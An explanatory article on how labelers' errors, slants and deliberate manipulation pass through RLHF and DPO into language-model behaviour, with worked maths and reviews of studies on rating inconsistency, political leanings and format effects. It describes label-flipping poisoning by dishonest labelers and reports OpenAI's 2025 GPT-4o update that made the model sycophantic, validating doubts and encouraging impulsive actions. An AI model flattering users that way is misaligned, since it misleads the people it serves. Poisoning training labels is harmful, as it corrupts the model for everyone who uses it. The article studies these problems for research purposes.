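# Bias and Manipulation by Human Labelers in Language Model Training Data, and How They Are Detected

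## How do human judgments become a language model's behaviour?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from very large collections of existing writing. That writing includes rudeness, errors and evasion, so prediction alone does not make a good assistant. Developers therefore add a later round of training, in which people write example answers for the program to copy and judge which of its own answers are better. People who are paid for this work are called annotators, raters, tutors or labelers. They often work through a vendor, a firm that recruits and manages labelers for the company developing the model (the client).

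A labeler may misread a question, hurry, follow an order to favour one sort of answer, or lie, and the model trains on the resulting label regardless. A slant is a consistent tilt of labels in one direction, whatever its cause or intent. Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what a model learns. Both are hard to detect, partly because the label on a pair of answers is usually a single bit, which records the labeler's choice but not the reason for it.

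### From guidelines to a label

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether their city should adopt rent control, and the model produces two answers. Answer A sets out the arguments on each side and gives no verdict. Answer B recommends against the policy and explains why. A preference pair consists of the prompt, the two answers and a label marking one of them as better.

Before labelers see a pair of responses, the client influences their choice by writing guidelines that tell them what to prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on these methods, describes guidelines as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities, which the client and vendor settle after signing a contract. One rule might favour balance on contested political questions, and another a direct answer to a direct question. The two rules conflict when the direct question is about rent control,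 and the labeler has to decide which matters more.

The labeler then marks a position on a scale. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from early work at Anthropic that doesn't allow ties. Developers commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer won. The label is also purely relative, so if both answers are wrong, the winner is just the less bad of the two.

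A reviewer at the vendor or the client may check the labelers' work. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) identifies two usual standards: "gold" labels, which the client's own staff supply, and agreement, meaning how often labelers give the same label. Labelers who do poorly on either can lose their place. The client can also discard whole batches. In Lambert's account of a typical contract, the vendor delivers weekly batches over about six weeks, and the client can expect to discard a larger share of the early ones for poor quality. Review therefore also selects for labels that look right to the reviewer.

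*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic published case, OpenAI's InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. Coyne notes that one soft cut-off in the screening was 75% agreement with the researchers' own judgments. The labelers who passed agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and to save money the team had most comparisons labelled only once. The researchers acknowledged that they had aligned the model partly to their own preferences, since they wrote the instructions and answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room. The finished model sometimes hedged on simple questions that had a fairly clear answer. They suspected this was because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows, but they did not test this by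 retraining with different instructions.

### What the reward model learns

InstructGPT's comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts, a tiny fraction of what users might ask. To extend the labelers' judgments to new text, the developer trains a second network, called a reward model. It takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the reward. Training a language model to produce answers that get high rewards is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

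The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects rewards to labels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state it in a form equivalent to this:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the reward, $P$ is the probability that a labeler prefers A, and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability. $P$ depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. If the gap is zero, $P$ is 1/2.

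The reward model's loss, the quantity that training pushes down, follows directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The labeler chose $y_w$ and rejected $y_l$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one, and large when the rejected answer scores higher.

Suppose ten labelers compare the rent control pair and seven choose A. Their labels contribute $-7\log\sigma(d)-3\log\sigma(-d)$ to the loss, where $d$ is the reward gap. This is smallest when $\sigma(d)=0.7$, which gives $d=\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85. If two of the seven switch to B, the split is five to five and the best-fitting gap is 0, so there is no longer a preference for A. If a third switches, the gap is $\ln(4/6)$, about −0.41, and B scores higher.

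Few pairs get ten labels. When a pair has only one, its loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' scores grows, however large the gap becomes. In practice the gap stays finite, largely because the same network has to fit thousands of other pairs, some of them similar and labelled the other way. The seven and three labels are therefore more realistically spread across ten similar pairs, and the reward model learns to favour whatever the winning answers have in common. If labelers tend to choose answers that decline to take sides, the reward model will score such answers higher, including on questions that no labeler ever saw.

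Ouyang and colleagues tested how much what a reward model learns depends on which people label its training data. They split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and measured accuracy on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices in the left-out group, compared with 72.4% for labelers in the training data. So most of what the reward models had learned was common to the pool. The test could not detect a bias shared by the whole pool, because all five groups had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions.

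### From reward to behaviour

In the training step, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Rafailov and colleagues write the goal as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same model before this step. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart their output probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. Without the penalty the model can wander into text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

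This problem has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which implies that a modest shift in the labels can produce a large shift in the model's output. Training multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{d/\beta}$. If the two answers start out equally likely and $\beta=1$, the seven-to-three split among labelers gives odds of seven to three in the model. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds are $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800 to 1, so a 70% majority becomes near certainty. If three of the ten votes switched from A to B at that setting, the odds would be about 58 to 1 in favour of B. Real training stops short of the exact solution, so these figures show only a tendency.

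Direct preference optimization, or DPO, aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round. If the reward determines the best model, then the model determines the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is very expensive to estimate. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can apply to the language model directly:

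$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(s_w-s_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $s_w$ is the logarithm of the chosen answer's probability under $\pi$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $s_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected answer.

Each DPO update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Pairs that the model ranks against the label get more weight, so a flipped label, which marks the worse answer as better, has the most effect when the model disagrees with it. For the study of bias, the choice between RLHF and DPO matters less than the amount of mathematics suggests, because neither loss has a term for who gave a label or why.

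### Demonstrations, ratings, rubrics and clicks

Besides comparing answers, labelers write demonstrations, which are complete answers that the model is trained to reproduce. InstructGPT's first training stage used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* that a dishonest labeler who writes demonstrations can craft the text itself, whereas one who rates pairs most plausibly controls only the label on existing text.

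To rate harm, labelers assess a single answer, usually with yes-or-no questions such as whether it denigrates a protected class or gives harmful advice. Ouyang and colleagues collected such ratings to evaluate their models. They had earlier asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but stopped because labelers had to speculate too much about how someone might use the text. Developers can also use scores on single answers for training, by pairing the top-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one and treating the two as a preference pair.

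A scoring rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or another AI model applies to answers. When an AI model does the scoring, human judgment enters once, when someone writes the rubric, so one badly chosen line can affect every answer it is applied to. A user's thumbs-up, by contrast, rates only one answer, and the user has no alternative to compare it with, no guidelines and no pay. Lambert mentions training algorithms that can use such single-answer ratings directly.

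### Noise and slant

Suppose each labeler presses the wrong button with probability $e$, independently of the other labelers and of what the answers contain. If the true share preferring A is $p$, the recorded share is $p(1-e)+(1-p)e$. With $p=0.7$ and $e=0.2$, the recorded share is 0.62, and the fitted gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49. The errors move the recorded share toward one half, but as long as $e$ is below one half, the share stays above one half and A is still preferred. Because the signal is weaker, the developer must pay for about three times as many labels to establish the preference with the same confidence.

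A consistent slant can shift a model's behaviour even where random errors would not. For example, honest labelers might split evenly on a set of pairs in which one answer leans toward a particular political side. If one label in ten comes from somebody who always picks that side, its recorded share is 0.55 and the fitted gap is about 0.20. At $\beta=0.1$, that gap multiplies the odds of the favoured side by roughly seven. Random errors on the same pairs would leave the expected share at one half. Collecting more labels from the same pool would make the estimate of the gap more precise but would not correct the slant.

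Careless labelers add noise when they click at random, but they add bias without meaning to when they save time by picking the longer answer or reading only the opening lines. Lambert lists a preference for longer answers and undue weight on how an answer begins among the known biases in preference data, and warns that such biases pass easily into the final model.

### Who can bend a label, and why

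The labeler makes the choice, but other people influence it and decide whether it is used. A reviewer can reject it. The vendor decides whom to hire, how to pay them and which work to pass on, while the client writes the guidelines, picks the prompts and keeps or discards the batches. A state can influence either company through law or informal pressure. Users supply prompts as well as clicks. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so those customers largely determined which questions the labelers worked on.

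Suppose a labeler chooses B for the rent control pair. This could be honest disagreement with the majority, if the labeler thought about it and concluded that a plain recommendation serves the user better. It could be error, if they mixed up the two columns, or low effort, if they skimmed and took the more confident answer. It could be an instructed preference, if the guidelines told them to prefer answers critical of rent control, and the preference then belongs to whoever gave that instruction. Or it could be covert manipulation, if the labeler wants the model to oppose rent control and presents a political choice as a judgment of quality. The dataset entry is the same in all five cases, but the remedies have little in common. For example, clearer guidelines may reduce error without stopping a labeler who is lying.

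Whether a labeler who disagrees is making an error depends on what the client hired labelers to do. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Labelers may apply the client's judgment to cases the client has no time for, and then a labeler who departs from the client's view is wrong. They may provide evidence, either about facts, where disagreement suggests that somebody is mistaken, or about what a community thinks, where the spread of opinion is the finding. Or they may have some authority of their own as a representative sample of the public, and then neither gold labels nor high agreement is a sensible test. Coyne places InstructGPT in the first role. A 2022 Anthropic project falls mainly in the second, because its researchers let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit. Many published instructions don't state the role, and Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why agreement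 is often low. That seems right, and it means that some labelling looks unreliable because the client didn't make clear what it was asking.

### Human labels in 2026

Developers now get much of their training signal from sources other than human judgments. In mathematics and programming, a script can compare an answer with a known result or run code against tests, without a labeler or reward model. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace the change from InstructGPT's single pipeline, through 2024 recipes that combined demonstrations, DPO and checkable rewards, to 2026 recipes in which developers train several specialist models and then train one general model to match their outputs. AI feedback has also replaced many human comparisons. In constitutional AI, for instance, a language model judges answers against principles that people wrote.

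Human judgment remains part of the process even with these methods. No script can test whether an explanation is clear or an answer on rent control is fair, and Lambert writes that the reasoning models trained on checkable problems still use large amounts of RLHF. With AI feedback, the human judgments come from whoever wrote the principles and from the people whose writing and labels trained the judging model.

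Company disclosures confirm this. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic stated that it engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data from reinforcement learning, and its Transparency Hub (2026) states that the training mix for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user feedback. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes data that the company and its vendors create, some of it with experienced professionals, and data from users of ChatGPT and Codex. It also lists synthetic text from earlier models, including GPT-5.6. Since OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 partly on material from human trainers, older human judgments can reach the newer model indirectly through this text.

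The disclosures do not give the proportions of human and AI preference data in the latest models, and Lambert describes the balance as unknown. Lambert also reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

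## Do honest labels measure what people prefer?

The Bradley-Terry model treats each label as evidence of a preference the labeler already holds. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels reflect no stable preference, even when the labeler answers in good faith. They say developers should identify which labels reflect a stable preference before working out how to combine them.

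The argument that honest labels may not measure preferences comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found that they were only weakly correlated. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, giving what researchers call non-attitudes. People do this to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option can change a survey's results a lot. Psychologists later found that people also form preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A labeler comparing two answers on rent control may never have thought about what makes a good answer.

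Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four categories:

- A non-attitude comes from someone with no preference on the matter, so it carries no information about values.
- A constructed preference is a judgment that the labeler assembles during the task, and it changes with whatever seems important at that moment.
- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, such as a confusing scale or an answer that the labeler didn't read.
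- A genuine preference reflects the labeler's own views and should survive a second asking or a change of wording.

They would discard or downweight non-attitudes (answers from people who have no real opinion), ask better questions where people form their preferences while answering, and fix tasks whose design distorts the answers. Genuine preferences are worth training on even when they conflict.

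### How often labelers contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two public datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues paired similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more. By that standard, 19.9% of the PRISM pairs (136 of 683) and 35.7% of the PluriHarms pairs (240 of 673) were inconsistent.

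Both figures probably overstate the problem. Nearly all of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the rest, the labeler may have liked one answer better. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four of these pairs differed in ways that should affect the rating. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. Li and colleagues had also deliberately filled their dataset with borderline cases, which people are likely to rate less consistently.

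Some of the contradictions are still hard to explain away. Two of the equivalent prompts asked for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one person rated the first 100 and the second 0. The average rating also differed by 15 points between the two wordings, so the wording affected more than a few erratic individuals.

For the strictest test, the researchers took 44 PRISM cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer from the same model. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One labeler scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could find that answer either balanced or evasive.

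The classification is the weakest part of the study. The researchers could not observe what labelers were thinking, so they inferred it from the content. They classed the greeting as a non-attitude because they could not imagine anyone having a preference about it. Their finding that all 18 contradictions on generic content were non-attitudes therefore follows largely from how they defined the category. Because they examined only contradictory ratings, the 25 cases out of 44 cannot be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

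People also change their minds when choosing between two answers, the more usual format for training data, although a 100-point scale leaves more room for inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them judged some of the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, developers who discard the strength of a preference lose information about which labels people would repeat.

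### Are inconsistent labelers more lenient?

Contradictions would matter less if they cancelled out. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that in harm ratings they do not. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and gave each labeler $a$ an inconsistency ratio for each theme $t$:

$$I_{a,t}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_a^{\mathrm{rand}}(t)\big]}$$

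The ratio divides the variance of a labeler's ratings within the theme by the variance expected from equally large random sets of that labeler's ratings. Labelers with below-median ratios, who were more consistent, rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than those above the median. The researchers conclude that unstable labelers are more permissive, and that averaging everyone's ratings makes the resulting standard more lenient.

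The 13.2-point gap could also arise without anyone changing their mind. The prompts in PluriHarms run from benign to plainly harmful, so a theme can contain both mild and severe requests. A labeler who tells them apart will have a high variance within the theme, while one who rates everything to do with self-harm at around 90 will have a low variance and a high average. The ratio would then count the first labeler's discernment as inconsistency. Repeated ratings of the same prompts would show which explanation is right, but PluriHarms has none.

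The researchers also report that filtering out inconsistent labelers flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five labelers per prompt and took a majority vote. The label differed from the whole pool's on 17 of the 150 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, or 28 prompts. Removing the inconsistent labelers would then account for about 11%, which is still a large share of safety labels to depend on who was in the pool. Nobody has yet shown that this filtering produces a better reward model, and Ghafouri and colleagues call this an open question.

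### Inattention, noise and missing opinions

Ghafouri and colleagues report that the contradictions persist among labelers who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items. They also found that age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not screen it out at recruitment. A small group of bad workers is therefore an unlikely explanation, but ordinary lapses in attention remain possible, since a person can pass an attention check and skim the next item.

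A more technical objection is that statisticians can already model unreliable labelers, for example by giving each one a separate error rate. The researchers answer that a single noise model would fail to distinguish cases that need different treatment. The 68% repeat rate shows why this could matter. Suppose labelers have a firm preference on every pair but record the wrong one with probability $e$ each time. They will repeat themselves with probability $(1-e)^2+e^2$, which equals 0.68 when $e=0.2$. Now suppose they have firm preferences on only 36% of pairs and toss a coin on the others. The repeat rate is $0.36+0.64/2$, which is also 0.68. Collecting more labels per pair will recover the labelers' preferences in the first case, but in the second most of the extra labels will go to pairs where there is no firm preference to recover.

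Labels chosen at random waste money but, like other random errors, don't slant the data. Constructed preferences can even be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a labeler would choose A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably train on that as a weak preference for A. They also argue that the leniency of inconsistent labelers is hard to account for with a noise model. This argument is less convincing, because random answers on a scale from 0 to 100 average about 50, which looks lenient wherever careful labelers average more than that.

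The greater danger is that people without an opinion rely on the same irrelevant cue. A labeler with no view on rent control may choose the longer answer because it looks more thorough. Showing labelers the same items twice, a routine check, would not expose this, because someone who always picks the longer answer is consistent. It would also miss differences in how labelers understand the guidelines. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can label consistently while measuring something different.

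### Biases that careful labelers share

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 preference pairs from a collection that developers use to train reward models. When only one answer used list-style formatting, labelers chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Preferring a list need not be a mistake, since it can make an answer easier to use, but a reward model can learn to reward lists even when they don't help.

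To separate form from content, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length or vagueness, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Across five features, the exaggeration had a slight negative correlation with human choices (−0.12) and a clear positive one with a reward model's choices (+0.36). The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. They agreed with people most often on lists, which both mostly preferred. So part of what looks like labeler bias in a finished model arises in training, when the reward model learns to rely too heavily on a loose association in the labels.

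The evidence on length is mixed. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found no sign that their labelers favored longer answers. Chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. They warn against generalizing from this, and answers that short left little room for padding. Length may influence labelers more when answers are too long to read closely. A confident tone could also sway labelers on claims they can't check. The closest feature Bharadwaj and colleagues measured was jargon, and labelers favored it only slightly.

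Researchers have studied agreeableness more. They call a model sycophantic when it flatters users or tells them what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers, and trusted the model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

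People want only so much flattery, though. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users were less satisfied with a deliberately objective assistant (3.76) than with an ordinary one (4.41), but the ordinary one also averaged higher than both of two sycophantic versions. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), perceived warmth fell in most conditions once the answers became openly sycophantic. Together, the experiments suggest that people mark down an assistant for contradicting them more reliably than they reward it for flattering them.

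This bias probably affects users more than paid labelers. The participants in these experiments were mostly judging an AI's response to their own opinions or problems. A labeler who rates an answer to a stranger has less reason to enjoy the AI's agreement. The human judges in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues rated answers to strangers, and they chose the sycophantic answer only about half the time. Labelers who write their own prompts are more like users in this respect.

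### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, and then withdrew it because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By April 27 the company could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On April 28 it began restoring the previous version.

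The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

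A small change in the balance between reward signals can have this effect. In an invented example, the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 below a plain one, and user feedback scores it 0.2 above. The total is −0.1, so training discourages flattery. If the primary signal loses half its weight, the total becomes +0.05 and training encourages flattery. With $\beta=0.1$ in the formula for the exact solution, training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by about 0.37 in the first case and about 1.65 in the second. A mild bias in honest feedback can therefore do no visible harm until something else in the training changes.

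OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before release. The company tried the model on a small group of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it, and the results were good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and decided to release the model because users had responded well. It later said this was "the wrong call". The trial relied on the same kind of judgment as the new reward signal, so a bias toward agreeable answers would have raised the model's score in both training and the trial.

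This episode could have happened without anyone being careless or dishonest. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering answer may be accurately reporting that they liked it, but OpenAI was using that rating to estimate whether the answer was good for them. The case is weaker evidence about paid labelers, because their guidelines can require them to penalise flattery. The evidence also comes from the company's own account, which doesn't break down how much each change contributed.

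### Rating an answer and choosing between two

The format of the task also affects the label. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people may choose A over B but score B higher when they rate the two separately. Lambert writes that developers mostly train on comparisons.

Bansal and colleagues collected both kinds of judgment on 500 pairs of answers. The two formats gave different results on 59% of the pairs. In most of these, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners on 14% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner. But different workers did each task, so some of this is ordinary disagreement between people.

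Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, removed that problem by having the same 33 graduate students do both tasks on 720 items from an Anthropic dataset. A student's separate ratings implied the same result as their direct comparison 60% of the time, while two different students making direct comparisons agreed 59% of the time. By this measure, changing the format altered the labels about as much as changing the person, though reversals were less common within one person (12%) than between two (19%). The students did the tasks at different times and never judged an item twice in the same format, so some of the differences between formats may arise because people sometimes change their answers even when the format stays the same.

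Students agreed with each other about as much in one format as in the other, so neither was clearly more reliable. This weakens a common reason for preferring comparisons. Most items that divided students in one format did not divide them in the other. A developer who discards contested items as too ambiguous may therefore be discarding items that labelers would have agreed on if the question had been asked differently.

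The wording of the guidelines also matters. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement from 0.81 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, even though the labelers considered the versions equivalent. Its own study with ten labelers found a similar drop. Labelers' assumptions about the AI can change their answers too. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long detour. Someone who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road, and someone who expects mistakes will prefer the detour. In their study, priming participants with different beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred.

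These effects can also change the results when finished models are compared. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5, and had each pick the best of 64 answers to new questions. Human judges then evaluated both sets of picks against answers from the same rival model. When the judges compared answers directly, the reward model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When they rated answers separately, the improvements were 4.3 and 5.0 points. Comparisons would therefore have looked like much better training data to a developer who tested with comparisons, but not to one who tested with ratings.

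## Do labelers' political leanings reach the model?

Researchers have repeatedly found that language models tend to give left-leaning answers to political questions. One possible cause is the people who label the training data. For this to be true, liberals and conservatives would have to label the same answers differently, and the difference would have to persist through training and be large enough to account for the slant in finished models. There is some evidence that labels differ and that training preserves part of the difference. The case that labelers explain the slant is much weaker, because reward models can pick up a political lean from data in which nobody expressed a political preference.

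### Do liberals and conservatives rate answers differently?

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had politically diverse participants rate posts for toxicity. The more conservative participants were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic, but more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. Because these differences run in opposite directions, a developer could not correct for conservatives' politics by adding a fixed amount to every rating.

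For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to rate chatbot answers. Each person rated five answers on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for 27,375 ratings in all. Every prompt was about gender. The answers came from an open model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to reply as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. Any effect of raters' politics on their ratings should appear with material like this.

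People who rated the same answer gave it different scores about 85% of the time, but their politics predicted their scores on only some measures. Conservatives rated the answers as more sensitive and more emotionally aware than liberals did. The researchers detected no difference between the two groups in ratings of toxicity, stereotypical bias or helpfulness.

The paper reports two political differences of about 27% each, which are changes in odds, not in ratings. If a liberal has an even chance of agreeing that an answer is emotionally aware, a comparable conservative has about a 56% chance. The researchers estimated the effects of 14 demographic categories on five kinds of rating. With 70 estimates, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the political results (p = 0.006 and 0.010) are weaker evidence than they appear. The sample contained 208 conservatives and 587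 liberals, and the researchers treated German and American conservatives as one group.

Small differences could still matter, because training magnifies them. Suppose liberals choose the left-leaning answer on 60% of a set of pairs and conservatives on 40%, and three-quarters of the labelers are liberal. The recorded share is then 55%, the same as when a committed partisan supplies one label in ten in an evenly split pool, and training with $\beta=0.1$ again multiplies the odds of the left-leaning answer by about seven. If the two groups instead choose it on 53% and 47% of pairs, the recorded share is 51.5% and the factor is about 1.8. The labelers in these examples are all honest, but a developer could not tell from the recorded share alone whether it came from the makeup of the pool or from a few determined partisans.

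### Does one group's feedback produce a different model?

To test this, Ali and colleagues used DPO to fine-tune two copies of each of seven open models, one on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness and the other on conservatives'. The models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Both groups contributed the same number of ratings, but each training set was small because the 208 conservatives had supplied only 1,040 ratings on this question.

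GPT-4o-mini then scored each new answer 1 if it showed emotional awareness and 0 if it did not. Averaged over the seven models, liberal feedback produced a score 0.049 higher than conservative feedback (p = 0.010), or about five more emotionally aware answers in every hundred. A user would be unlikely to notice this difference in a few conversations, but it is more than half the 0.083 increase from fine-tuning on everybody's emotional-awareness ratings.

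The same liberal and conservative models did not differ detectably in toxicity (p = 0.500). They had been trained on ratings of emotional awareness, so this comparison tested only for spillover into toxicity. It does not show that training on liberals' and conservatives' toxicity ratings would produce equally toxic models.

Conservatives rated the answers as more emotionally aware than liberals did, yet models trained on their feedback scored lower on emotional awareness. These findings are compatible because DPO learns from which of two answers was rated higher, so a tendency to rate every answer higher cancels out. The groups may have ranked answers differently, or conservatives' ratings may have been noisier, giving the models less to learn from. Conservatives did agree with one another slightly less than liberals on toxicity (0.33 against 0.39, corrected for chance). But noise is not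 an obvious explanation, because Black participants agreed with one another more than White participants did (0.44 against 0.35), and their feedback also led to lower emotional-awareness scores.

The choice of judge could also have produced the gap. If GPT-4o-mini's standard of emotional awareness is closer to the liberal raters', models trained on liberal feedback will score higher even if both sets of models learned their own raters' preferences equally well. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores about 85% of the time on a sample of 50 answers, but they may have shared its standard.

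Some technical choices mattered more than who gave the ratings. Training on every individual rating lowered the models' average toxicity by 0.242 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on the majority vote lowered it by 0.158, and training only on unanimous ratings, which also left fewer examples, lowered it by 0.039. Using women's ratings instead of men's made a difference of 0.035. A developer who balances a labeler pool and then takes majority votes may therefore lose much of the range of views that the balancing was meant to preserve.

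### What happens when the training data is openly political?

The experiment by Ali and colleagues measured emotional awareness, not political opinion, so it does not show that liberal feedback makes a model more liberal. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured opinions directly in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, although they trained on survey answers instead of labelers' ratings. They had a language model rewrite questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, as casual messages to a chatbot. The same model wrote replies arguing for each possible answer. In the Democrats' training set, the chosen reply argued for the answer most common among Democrats, and the rejected reply argued for another. They built the Republicans' set the same way.

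The researchers used DPO to train four open models on each party's set of 28,170 pairs, then tested them on questions left out of the training. Before training, the models' preferred answer matched the most common Democratic answer on about 40% of the questions, and training on the Democrats' set raised this to 53%. Training on the Republicans' set raised the match with the most common Republican answer from 35% to 42%. Preference data can change a model's political opinions, including on questions that do not appear in the data.

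Ordinary preference data contains far less political content than the data in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, where every pair rewarded a one-sided answer to a question on which the parties' most common answers differed. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) analysed the DPO data for OLMo 3, an open model, and classified only about 2.3% of the documents as leaning left or right. The results from Zhao and colleagues therefore indicate what concentrated political labels can do, but are a poor guide to the effect of a few liberal labelers rating recipes and computer code.

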